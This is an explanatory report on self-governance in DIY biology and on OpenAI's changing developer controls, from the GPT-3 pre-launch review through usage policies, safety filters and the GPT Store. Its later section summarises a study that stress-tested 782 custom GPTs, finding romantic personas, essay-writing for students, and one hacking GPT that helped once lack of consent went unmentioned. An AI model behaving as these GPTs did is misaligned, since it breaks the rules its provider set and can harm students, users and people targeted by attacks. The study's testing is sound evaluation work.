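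Suppliers provide another check. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make DNA to order, have voluntarily agreed with other suppliers to ship only to "valid business locations" and to refuse home addresses and post office boxes. Experimenters told Mehlman and colleagues that the suppliers don't verify the address, so a made-up company name is enough. Others have registered a real business to get a business address.

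In *Envisioning grassroots science* (2025), Eireiner reports that British hobbyists valued community laboratories partly because they could get materials there that they couldn't order to their homes. A supplier's refusal to ship to homes can therefore have a useful side effect, because hobbyists who join a laboratory for its materials also have to follow its rules.

Some companies sell directly to hobbyists. A *New Yorker* writer who had done no laboratory work since high school bought a $209 kit from The Odin, a California company, and spent a weekend making bacteria resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. Bacteria with that resistance are already common in American meat, so the experiment added little danger.

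### Just One Giant Lab

The movement's largest attempt at common safety rules came during the COVID-19 pandemic. Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform that three experienced DIY biologists had launched in 2019, opened a programme for coronavirus projects in early 2020, and more than 4,000 people joined. Anyone could propose a project without vetting.

Researchers studied how the participants dealt with biosafety. They searched the platform's public chat channels from March to August 2020 for safety-related terms and analysed about 1,300 pages of material. In 2021 they interviewed 31 people: 13 who had worked on or discussed biosafety, 12 who had run or joined projects, and 6 of JOGL's leaders.

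The first worries arose when some participants suggested collecting swabs and others quickly pointed out that this would bring the virus into their laboratories. On 11 March JOGL's chief executive, Thomas Landrain, proposed a biosafety board. By early April its ten members had published fifteen pages of guidelines on risk assessment and sample collection. In the guidelines, the board also ruled out tests on people or animals without prior approval and told participants not to offer diagnostic tests to the public. The board could work this fast because several of its members had worked on biosafety in the movement for years and the handbook was already in draft.

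They found it harder to agree on how much power the board should have. Some participants wanted it to approve projects and expel dangerous ones, but most board members preferred to give advice. They doubted that volunteers would accept orders, and they had no procedure for violations or appeals. They also worried about being liable if a project they had approved hurt someone, a risk that could have put off the outside professionals they hoped to recruit. The board became advisory, and JOGL's leaders kept the power to exclude people.

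Nine of the twelve project participants knew about the guidelines. Eight of those nine had received small grants from JOGL, which required applicants to tick a box agreeing to follow the guidelines. The three who didn't know about them had received no grant. The sample is tiny, but people seem to notice safety rules when money depends on them. However, none of the twelve mentioned using the guidelines, although some of their projects involved no biological samples.

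The participants lacked follow-up more than written advice. Nobody checked whether projects complied, and the board had neither the time nor the money to find out who had been trained. Some leaders and board members even had trouble finding the guidelines. By late 2020, nobody had posted in the safety channel for months.

Around then a group called RaDVaC, which had published instructions for making and taking a home-made COVID-19 vaccine, showed interest in joining. JOGL's leaders and two board members held an informal video call with the group, after which RaDVaC stopped taking part in the chat. One interviewee recalled that JOGL had "shut down" the group, while another said JOGL had declined to work with it but hadn't expelled it. Two interviewees credited the guidelines with the outcome, but the board never formally reviewed the project, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered.

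### People who experiment on themselves

Josiah Zayner, who has a doctorate in biophysics and founded The Odin, injected himself with CRISPR-edited DNA during a livestream in 2017. He hoped to grow more muscle by disabling a gene called myostatin, but the injection didn't work. In 2018 another biohacker injected himself with a supposed herpes treatment, also on a livestream.

In November 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stated that any use of CRISPR in humans was gene therapy, and that it was illegal to sell do-it-yourself gene therapy kits for self-administration without FDA approval. By 2023 the agency had not taken enforcement action against any individual DIY biologist. It has limited staff to oversee thousands of small operations, and inspectors might need a warrant to enter a home.

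California passed a law in 2019, in response to Zayner, requiring sellers of gene therapy kits to label them as not for self-administration. According to *MIT Technology Review*, no product then on sale met the law's definition of a kit.

Many DIY biologists distanced themselves from self-experimentation. Canadian organisers told Eireiner that self-experimenters like Zayner disregarded their own and other people's safety, and one said that regulators trusted the community because "they recognise we're not Josiah Zayner". BioCurious likewise bans injections. People have also asked biohackers for help with their own or a relative's illness. The handbook advises laboratories to ignore such requests, decline with compassion or refer the person to professionals.

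Other biohackers object to outside limits on principle. Meredith Patterson's *Biopunk Manifesto* (2010) describes freedom of inquiry as as basic a right as free speech. Zayner suggested at a 2019 conference that experimenters working with patients might go to countries with less oversight. Someone with these views can buy materials and work at home without ever encountering a safety committee.

### The law in three countries

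The main legal difference is whether a hobbyist may modify an organism at home. The table draws on Mehlman and colleagues and on Eireiner.

| Country | Genetic modification at home | Officials' dealings with DIY biologists |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general ban; several agencies regulate particular products and uses | The FBI keeps in touch; the FDA issues warnings |
| Germany | Illegal outside a licensed laboratory | State agencies oversee laboratories, but DIY biologists struggle to find the right office |
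| United Kingdom | Illegal outside a registered laboratory | The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) answers queries but has little regular contact |

American biosafety rules for research mostly apply as a condition of federal funding. The National Institutes of Health oversees federally funded projects and research at institutions that receive federal funding, so it does not oversee self-funded hobbyists. German regulators follow the precautionary principle, treating an uncertain risk as if it were real. Most German community laboratories avoid genetic modification altogether.

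In Britain the number of community laboratories has fallen. London Biohackspace opened in 2011, and one organiser said the "craze" peaked around 2016 and 2017. Laboratories in Manchester and Nottingham have since stopped their biology work. In 2022 only two community laboratories, in London and Cambridge, had notified the HSE so that they could do genetic modification.

One possible explanation for the British scene's decline is the notification rules, particularly the 2014 regulations, which require anyone who modifies an organism to notify the HSE. The timing only weakly supports this, because the scene kept growing for two or three years after the regulations appeared. Organisers blamed high rents, a shortage of suitable premises and money, and the loss of members and volunteers caused by the pandemic. Germany also has strict rules, yet Eireiner found that its scene was still growing,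 largely online and in borrowed spaces.

The rules may still have kept some people out. One British organiser told Eireiner that no policy had been a barrier to their own laboratory, but also called the barriers to starting genetic work "very, very, very high". Eireiner interviewed only seven people in Britain and found them through events, laboratories and referrals, so the interviews probably missed anyone who gave up after reading the regulations.

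### Why there have been so few accidents

Mehlman and colleagues found "no reports of dangerous lapses" in community laboratories and judged the existing mix of law and self-regulation adequate for now. Supporters of self-regulation see this record as evidence that the norms work. They can also point to cases where someone intervened before any harm was done, as when JOGL's participants talked one another out of collecting swabs. Canadian DIY biologists told Eireiner that a person can hardly succeed without help, which means that others usually know what that person is doing. In *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (*EMBO Reports*, 2021), Sundaram objects that policy discussions tend to ignore how much oversight DIY laboratories already have, and questions whether unregulated work must be unsafe or regulated work safer.

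The other explanation is that amateurs have been able to do very little harm. Jefferson and colleagues (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, stress tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only through practice at the bench. They found that amateurs struggled with even rudimentary experiments. Three German journalists needed €3,500 and months of trial and error to make their sushi test. Most of JOGL's projects never reached a stage where biosafety mattered. A Canadian organiser told Eireiner that community laboratories were "really too small" for the mistakes and crimes that happen at universities.

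The best evidence for this second explanation comes from the self-experimenters, who publicly ignored the community's norms. Mehlman and colleagues found no sign of serious harm from the self-experiments, and that finding can be explained by the weakness of home-made treatments but not by good norms.

In community laboratories, the effects of norms and limited means are hard to separate. A member's yeast experiment is harmless because yeast is, but the member is using yeast partly because the safety committee would have rejected something more dangerous. For people working alone at home, the norms are much weaker, and limited means probably matter more.

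The need for tacit knowledge offers limited reassurance, because most of the DIY biologists who answer surveys have scientific training. They lack equipment, materials and money, which are easier to acquire than years of practice. One 2026 estimate put the cost of a plausible home laboratory for molecular biology at as little as $16,000. That year the authorities found an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house, which shows that someone can get the equipment into a home, though not that hobbyists are doing so.

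The checks on suppliers have also weakened in the United States. Many companies voluntarily compare DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences. A federal framework would have made this screening a condition of research funding from April 2025. An executive order paused the framework that May and called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) lists DIY biology among the research spaces with weak oversight, because such a decentralised movement struggles to keep to consistent standards.

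By contrast, the organisers Eireiner interviewed between 2020 and 2022 were short of money, trained volunteers and time, and an HSE official didn't consider DIY biology a pressing concern. But Eireiner acknowledges that her sample probably under-represents people who work alone at home, whom the community's norms reach least.

Neither side has a count of accidents to argue from, because nobody keeps one. Garages usually lack the procedures that university laboratories have for reporting a spill or an infection, so an accident there may never become known unless someone falls seriously ill. Mehlman and colleagues propose that DIY biologists accept an ethical duty to report rogue experiments. They also suggest a voluntary review board that could arrange liability insurance for people who submit their projects, though the board would need its own insurance, and the cost of insurance is what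 closed Ask a Biosafety Expert.

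## 2020 to early 2023: the provider approves each application

For more than two years, OpenAI required the first people who built on its models to get its approval before they launched anything. It could turn them down because it controlled access to the models, much as the organisers of a community laboratory can turn down an experiment because they control the equipment.

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta. It offered models from the GPT-3 family, which continue any text they receive. Given the first lines of a recipe, for example, GPT-3 writes the rest. Developers had to join a waiting list before they could experiment, and then needed OpenAI's approval for each application.

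OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping its successor, GPT-3, on the company's own computers. Renting out access would help pay for research. OpenAI also hoped a hosted service would reach smaller organisations, because the models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used a published copy. Finally, hosting would let OpenAI cut off access to anyone whose application proved harmful, which mattered because the company couldn't predict what people would build and couldn't recall a model once it was published.

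By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That is at most one or two applications per hundred developers, though many of the developers were presumably only experimenting. OpenAI noticed that many had no background in AI or software engineering, and that for several this was their first experience of programming or of any API.

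### The review form

A developer with a finished application filled in a Pre-Launch Review Request. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), an unofficial handbook, advised readers to draft their answers in another document because the form had so many questions. OpenAI gave applicants the same advice because refreshing the page erased their answers.

Applicants gave their name, the email address on their account, a website and a LinkedIn profile. The identity check was light, since applicants without a LinkedIn profile could write "N/A" and those without a company could write "Personal Usage". They then described the application in up to five lines and answered questions about their plans for growth.

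Developers also had to film the application working. The video could run up to two minutes per feature and had to show at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. A parent launching the homework helper would have had to type something off-topic or rude on camera, and would have seen how it responded before any child did.

Applicants also stated the longest message an end user could type and the longest reply the model could give. They described their end users and listed precautions, such as rate limits, content filters, a person to check the output, or a notice that an AI had written the text. OpenAI was most worried about applications that allowed "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts".

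The company usually replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

### What OpenAI refused

OpenAI's use-case guidelines gave developers some idea of what it would approve. The example in Tingiris's book, a program that answered questions only from a file of prepared answers, counted as "Almost-always approvable". But OpenAI judged every application separately, and Tingiris warned that the only way to find out whether one would be approved was to go through the review.

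In February 2021 OpenAI made clear that it would not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025). Chatbots needed a clear business purpose or some other definite value to the user. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked about building an open-ended conversational AI and was told it was not allowed, because people might become attached to it, misuse it or turn to it for medical or legal advice.

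The rules also kept changing, and the changelog lists seven revisions between February 2021 and June 2022. In another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had disallowed their type of chatbot when they were halfway through building it. One participant suspected that the company had banned romantic chatbots only to avoid bad publicity. Another had more sympathy for the rules after building a general-knowledge chatbot without the content filter. The chatbot answered questions about visiting Hawaii very well, but then generated a reply claiming that using racist slurs was not racist.

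Developers whose ideas were acceptable might still have to add rate limits, user verification or human checks before launch. OpenAI also capped the length of replies because it expected people to use GPT-3 to write long pieces of disinformation. When it piloted longer replies, it found that the caps had had little effect on violations (*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, 2022). This is one of the few published findings on whether these requirements worked.

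### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, the best-known GPT-3 application, was a text game from the Utah startup Latitude that let players type any action and used a model to write what happened next. It launched on GPT-2 in December 2019 and had over a million players six weeks later, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Latitude added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI featured the game in its marketing. It also exempted Latitude from the content filters it required most customers to use, as WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports.

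OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children. In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it learned of such stories in early 2021 and contacted OpenAI on its own initiative. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit them, and Latitude agreed with the decision. But Latitude says it had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked fantasy violence and all sex. The company wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real".

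Latitude began testing a rushed filter on 26 April without telling players. The filter flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop", and an automatic system banned some players by mistake. Latitude also announced that staff would review flagged stories, including private ones. Many players accepted the ban on sexual content involving children but were furious that strangers might read what they had written for themselves. The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

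Some of the banned players hadn't written the offending passages. According to Latitude, members of the game's community found "unsafe data" in the text the company had used to adapt the model to the game. Latitude removed that text, then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too, so the game sometimes produced prohibited content by itself.

The players' fears about privacy soon proved justified. In May 2021, a contractor labelling data for one of OpenAI's suppliers posted about 100 excerpts from their stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude was slow to tell its players, partly on its lawyers' advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve all its communications.

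Unlike most small developers, Latitude had lawyers and a very popular game, but it still had little bargaining power because OpenAI was its only supplier of language models. OpenAI could change the rules, set the deadline and delay an announcement, while Latitude dealt with the angry players.

Latitude's main protection was that it could eventually leave OpenAI. It stopped reading players' stories in August 2021 and later moved to other providers. Some players left sooner. NovelAI, a new rival that used an open-source model outside OpenAI's control, attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server within days. By intervening, OpenAI probably stopped some abusive stories and sent others to services it couldn't monitor.

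The affair seems to have affected other developers as well. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in spring 2021, later wrote about a customer's text role-playing game in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Adler doesn't name the game, but the details fit AI Dungeon. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited all erotic uses of its models. Adler says the main concern was how attached users became to chatbots, and that OpenAI lacked the tools to manage erotic uses safely.

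### Project December

Jason Rohrer, a solo video game designer, launched Project December in 2020 using a borrowed beta-testing credential. The website let people chat with bots and create their own by writing a short description and a sample line of speech. Because GPT-3 was expensive, users bought credits, starting at $5, and each bot stopped working permanently after a limited amount of conversation. Rohrer's own bots included Samantha, a character who wanted to be the user's friend, and a character who wanted to destroy humanity.

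That September a user named Joshua Barbeau created a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died in 2012, and talked to it through the night. Fagone (2021) told Barbeau's story the following July in the *San Francisco Chronicle* article *The Simulation of Jessica*. Barbeau found the conversations comforting. One of Pereira's sisters doubted that this was a healthy way to grieve and asked what would happen to someone who came to depend on such a bot and then lost access to it.

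After the article appeared, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of publication, the company raised concerns about users training bots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer told CodeNewbie, a podcast for programmers, that the project had survived only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". He said the company now wanted him to record conversations and flag some of them. He refused because he considered this a gross violation of his users' privacy. OpenAI began cutting off his access around the start of September 2021. Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before he shut it down.

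OpenAI had given Rohrer the example of a depressed user who asks a bot whether to kill themselves, and the bot tells them to go ahead. Rohrer found the idea that chatbots could be dangerous "laughable" and said that consenting adults could decide for themselves. Later events support OpenAI's concern. Adler's essay mentions a 14-year-old who killed himself after suggesting to a chatbot on another service, Character.ai, that they could die together. But Rohrer had good reason to worry about monitoring, because months earlier a contractor hired to label sensitive AI Dungeon stories had posted some of them online.

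Project December also shows how easily a small developer could avoid the review. The site ran for about a year, and OpenAI seems to have acted only after a newspaper wrote about it and Rohrer asked for more capacity. He then had to accept the monitoring or lose access to GPT-3.

### How the gate came down

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list, crediting progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, but they still needed approval to launch. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, told Axios that the rate of misuse had "been really, really low" (*OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, 2021). The company also published new content guidelines that prohibited nine categories of content, including hate, spam, malware and political campaigning. It banned adult content because it couldn't yet reliably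 tell harmful material from acceptable material.

OpenAI ended the review in two steps, both before the date usually given. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, according to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies. From 9 November, they no longer had to register them.

OpenAI publicised the end of the review on 1 March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI listed it among changes made over the previous six months and said it was "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring".

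Building also became much cheaper. The review form had listed a price of roughly $60 per million tokens for davinci, the most capable GPT-3 model, while the ChatGPT model cost $2 per million. The price drop and the end of the review form came within a few months of each other.

### Whether the review was worth having

OpenAI also defended the change by saying that it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. This could mean that the review caught very little, or that developers read the guidelines and fixed or abandoned their worst ideas before applying. No public figures show how many applications OpenAI refused or how many harms the review prevented.

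In March 2022 OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for purposes that included racist role-play and spam about dubious medical products. It didn't say how many of these cases the review had caught and how many turned up later through monitoring. It said it was "actively exploring" ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

The two cases suggest that a check before launch was not enough. AI Dungeon's worst problems came from what players did with it, even though OpenAI already knew the application well and had promoted it. Project December had avoided scrutiny altogether. Monitoring could at least catch problems that developed after launch, without delaying hobbyists who had harmless ideas.

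OpenAI's review of a simple application took two business days, a short wait for someone who had spent weeks of evenings on a project. The waiting list took longer. Developers with unusual ideas were worst off, because they might build something for months before learning that OpenAI wouldn't allow it. It was much easier to get approval for a narrow tool for searching documents than for a chatbot with no particular purpose.

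The review also made developers describe their end users and think about misuse while they could still change the design. They had to do this only once, unless they later applied to add a feature, and some no doubt wrote what they thought OpenAI wanted to read. But automated monitoring doesn't require developers to think about these questions. OpenAI dropped the questions for ordinary applications in November 2022, four years before a new approval rule took effect. A parent who launched the homework helper in 2023 could skip the filmed test, and might not learn how the helper handled an off-topic or rude message until a child typed one.

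## 2023 to 2024: open sign-up, usage policies and stores for custom chatbots

After OpenAI stopped registering applications in November 2022, developers still had to accept its usage policies. Under its *Business terms* (2023), they did so by signing up for the API, even if they had not read the policies.

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate policies on applications and content into one. In the merged policy, OpenAI warned developers that it might ask them to change a product that broke the rules, and that they could lose their accounts for repeated or serious violations.

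OpenAI relied on monitoring to find violations. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it used automatic classifiers to detect prohibited content and could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who kept asking for it. Human reviewers checked the classifiers' work, and OpenAI investigated unusual patterns in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

The old review covered an application's purpose, whereas the monitoring mainly covered its inputs and outputs. A classifier can spot a request for malware in a single message, but it is much harder to tell from single messages that an app is posing as a doctor. OpenAI did sometimes act against an application because of its purpose. In January 2024 it banned the developer behind a chatbot of Dean Phillips, who was running for US president, and cited its usage policies. A presidential candidate's chatbot is much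 easier to notice than a hobbyist's, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the case as an example of providers enforcing their terms.

### Safety tools and their defaults

Providers also offered tools that let developers do some of the checking themselves. The table shows how the main tools and rules work in late 2026, alongside the providers' own checks.

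| Tool or rule | On by default? | Cost to the developer | What happens if the developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own monitoring | Yes | Nothing, though some replies arrive late | Errors and a warning email, then loss of access |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | No | Free within rate limits, plus a few hours of coding | The application shows whatever the model writes |
| OpenAI's safety identifiers | No | Free, but the application has to tell its users apart | One person's misuse can cut off everybody |
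| Google's core protections | Yes, permanently | Nothing | Google blocks the content anyway |
| Google's adjustable filters | No, for Gemini 2.5 and later models | A short setting in each request, and some harmless messages blocked | Only the model's training and the core protections remain |
| Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses | The rule always applies, but the developer has to arrange the review | A qualified person's time | Possible warning, limits or loss of access, if Anthropic finds out |

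OpenAI's moderation filter scores text in 13 categories but images in only six, so a hateful cartoon sent without any text gets a score of zero for hate. The filter can also flag a model's refusal because it discusses the harmful subject. If the parent's homework helper hid every flagged reply, it might hide a sensible answer to a child in distress. OpenAI keeps updating the filter, so developers may need to adjust their cut-off scores over time.

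Asking for the scores along with the model's reply saves a separate request. But in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster warned that this "doesn't protect you from OpenAI", because the flagged message still reaches the model. A developer who wants to keep a bad message from reaching the model still has to send it to the filter first and wait for the result.

Safety identifiers let OpenAI act against one end user instead of the whole account. The developer makes each one by scrambling a user's name or email address into a fixed code, so it needn't reveal who the user is. These codes replaced an older field that served the same purpose, according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*. They matter most for models that OpenAI considers especially capable of hacking. If OpenAI sees suspicious activity on one of these models from a user with an identifier,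 it may temporarily suspend that user after human review and warnings, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules on GPT-5, it blocks that person's code and says it currently can't reverse the block. It also expects the developer to stop blocked users from opening another account. In the science club, the other 29 children would keep their helper, but a child whom OpenAI blocked by mistake couldn't use it again under the same code.

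In July 2024, Google's *Safety setting* guide gave the default for its safety filters as "Block some", which blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is "Off", because of "the model's inherent safety". Google advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. A hobbyist who had never changed the settings could therefore have lost the filters by moving to a newer model.

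Developers can set a threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters. If a filter blocks something, the program receives an error instead of the text, so the developer has to write a message for the end user. The filters judge how likely content is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher score than "The robot slashed me up". According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the default method on Google's cloud service for businesses also considers severity, but there too the filters are off for newer models.

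Developers can't disable Google's protections against the worst content. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, treats personal legal, medical and financial advice as high-risk, along with decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. A qualified person who can change the model's recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The developer must also tell the recipient that AI helped produce it. General information is exempt, so an app may explain how eviction law works without review. But if it tells a tenant how to respond to their own eviction notice, a qualified person must check the answer first.

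A lone developer without a lawyer would probably have to drop that feature. They could also ignore the rule, since the review happens outside the API and Anthropic can't easily tell whether anyone did it.

Some of Anthropic's other requirements are much easier to meet. Every consumer chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI, at least at the start of each session or somewhere in the interface. The homework helper would need that notice and would have to follow extra guidelines because it serves children. Hobbyists who connect a model to machinery that could injure someone have more to do. Unless a qualified person reviews each command first, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and its safety limits can't depend on the model.

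### The rules of 10 January 2024

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI opened its GPT Store for custom GPTs and split its usage policy by service. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with written instructions. The user can also upload documents for it to consult and connect it to outside services, all without knowing how to program. Bai (2024) summarised the new rules in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

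The universal rules mostly restated the old restrictions, and developers on the API had further duties. Lunar AI (2024), a small firm, had a policy with the same date and almost the same wording as OpenAI's. Lunar AI's version makes developers "responsible for designing and implementing how your users interact with our technology" and bars them from compromising other people's privacy.

Makers of custom GPTs faced the most specific rules. They could not ask end users for sensitive identifiers, act on users' behalf without permission, use other people's content without authorisation, misrepresent a GPT's purpose or aim one at children under 13. To appear in the store, a GPT could not have profanity in its name or be "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities".

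The penalties for makers were milder than losing an account. According to Bai, they included warnings, limits on sharing, and exclusion from the store or from any future payments. Exclusion from the store or from payments would have mattered little to someone who made a GPT for fun and shared the link with friends.

The split lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI went back to one set of rules for all its products.

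### Girlfriends, cheating tools and doctors

By the time the store opened, users had made more than 3 million custom GPTs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. Many were private. OpenAI used automated and human checks to review each GPT before it could appear in the store, as Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues explain in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). OpenAI no longer required a review before publication for developers on the API.

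The review let a lot through, including chatbots whose names were enough to show the problem. Journalists at Quartz found romantic chatbots within two days of the opening, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check*. Rizwan (2024) reported in *OpenAIs Rules Breached* that a search for "girlfriend" turned up at least eight, including "Mean girlfriend" and "Your ex-girlfriend Jessica".

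TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling to keep a lid on all* notes that some of the chatbots disappeared in the four days between two press reports. OpenAI told Al-Sibai, a writer at Futurism, that it removed "as we see them" GPTs that broke its rules. Many were still in the store when the article appeared.

In March 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI incidents, recorded reports of other kinds of violation in *OpenAI's GPT Store Flooded with Copyright-Infringing and Policy-Violating Chatbots* (2024). The reports described GPTs that infringed Disney's and Marvel's copyrights or helped students get past AI detectors. That May, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) listed policy-violating services among the store's risks. It also criticised OpenAI for leaving the term "regulated activities" vague, which was probably unhelpful to anyone who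 wanted to make a GPT about health or law.

The largest press survey, Gizmodo's September article *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice*, identified more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break the rules. BypassGPT, which helped students evade AI detectors, had more than 50,000 uses. Bypass Turnitin Detection and a medical adviser called DoctorGPT each had more than 25,000. OpenAI was promoting BypassGPT and a "Therapist – Psychologist" on the store's front page. Some makers seemed to know what the rules prohibited. One GPT had "not legal advice" in its name but described itself as a "go-to expert" on Texas medical insurance.

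After Gizmodo sent its list to OpenAI, the pornography generators, deepfake tools and sports-betting advisers disappeared. Many others stayed, including popular cheating tools and medical chatbots. Medical chatbots can be hard to judge, since a GPT may explain an illness without advising a patient, but that doesn't explain why a cheating tool with its purpose in its name stayed up. OpenAI said it had acted against GPTs that violated its policies and that it used automated systems, human review and user reports to find them.

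Gizmodo judged the GPTs largely by how their makers advertised them. Someone has to test a GPT to find out what it will do, because one with a harmless name can still write a student's essay, and some with alarming names may refuse to do what their names suggest.

### The Madrid study

Rodriguez and colleagues did this for 782 custom GPTs and automated nearly every step. Most of the team worked at Spanish universities, including the Technical University of Madrid.

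They began by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", which matched OpenAI's rules on romance, privacy and academic dishonesty. The search took less than 25 minutes and returned 821 GPTs. They left out 19 that had no description and 20 for which the test failed for technical reasons.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the test prompts, using each GPT's title and description to make requests that fitted its subject but might lead it to break the relevant rule. Each GPT got five direct requests, with no role-play or other tricks. The team had also tried deceptive requests, but its members could hardly agree on which replies broke the rules.

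OpenAI offers no API for custom GPTs, so the team's software typed the prompts into the ChatGPT website. Paying users could send 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, asking every GPT five questions from a single account would take almost ten days.

GPT-4o also judged the answers. OpenAI's rules were too brief to apply consistently, so the team wrote longer versions with criteria and examples. GPT-4o received the prompt, the answer and the longer rule, then gave a verdict with a short reason. If it found a violation in any of the five answers, the team counted the custom GPT as non-compliant.

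To check the judge, one member of the team labelled 40 answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge matched the human labels on 39 of them, an accuracy of 0.975. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were real violations with the share of real violations that it flagged, was also 0.975 out of a possible 1.

Forty answers are a small test of the judge, and its errors add up because a GPT fails if any one of its five answers is flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in forty, about 12% of GPTs that had done nothing wrong would fail. Its actual error rate was probably lower, at least on cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of the GPTs failed.

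Overall, 459 of the 782 GPTs, or 58.7%, gave at least one violating answer. The groups differed enormously:

- *Romantic GPTs* failed in 98.0% of cases. Most took on the role of a partner or used the language of one, and some linked to outside services that offered similar chatbots.
- *Academic GPTs* failed in about two thirds of cases, mostly by writing complete essays or assignments on request. One of the most widely used advertised only that it could search and summarise documents, but it wrote a whole university essay when asked.
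- *Cybersecurity GPTs* failed in 7.4% of cases. These failures usually followed requests that left out whether the people affected had consented. One GPT refused a request that openly mentioned the lack of consent, then helped when the same request didn't bring it up.

GPTs with many users were about as likely to break the rules as those that hardly anybody had opened.

### The same questions put to the base model

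Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT, using the models that the custom GPTs were built on. They were able to repeat 688 of the 782 sets. The table shows the results for GPT-4, and those for GPT-4o were almost identical.

| | GPT-4 followed the rules | GPT-4 broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT followed the rules | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT broke the rules | 34 | 348 |

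Of the 382 custom GPTs that failed, 348 (91%) had a base model that failed the same set of questions, so most of the violations came from the underlying model. Customisation raised the overall failure rate slightly, from about 53% to about 56%.

These pass-or-fail counts don't show differences of degree. Several romantic GPTs were consistently much more affectionate than the base model, took on explicit romantic personas or advertised other companion services. Their makers must have set this up. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that customisation typically amplifies what the model already does and only occasionally adds a new kind of problem.

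A small developer who makes a study aid in good faith, and writes nothing about essays in its instructions, gets a chatbot that will probably write them. Under OpenAI's rules, the developer is responsible for that, even though it results from how OpenAI trained the model. The developer could add an instruction to refuse, but the study didn't test how well such instructions work. OpenAI could change the behaviour of every study aid in the store at once by changing the model, although ordinary ChatGPT users might not like the change.

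OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated" to romance, so making a virtual girlfriend broke the rule even if nobody used it. It makes little difference that plain ChatGPT would also flirt if asked. OpenAI could have found many of these GPTs by searching its own store, as the researchers did.

Money can't have been much of an obstacle to checking more thoroughly. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the prompts and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs. They estimate that five minutes of a human moderator's time would cost about $1.25 per GPT, or nearly $1,000 for the same set.

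### How far the 58.7% reaches

The figure describes three groups of GPTs that the team chose because OpenAI had rules against what they might do. It can't be applied to the whole store, where many GPTs have nothing to do with romance, hacking or homework. The total would also have been much lower with more cybersecurity GPTs and fewer romantic ones.

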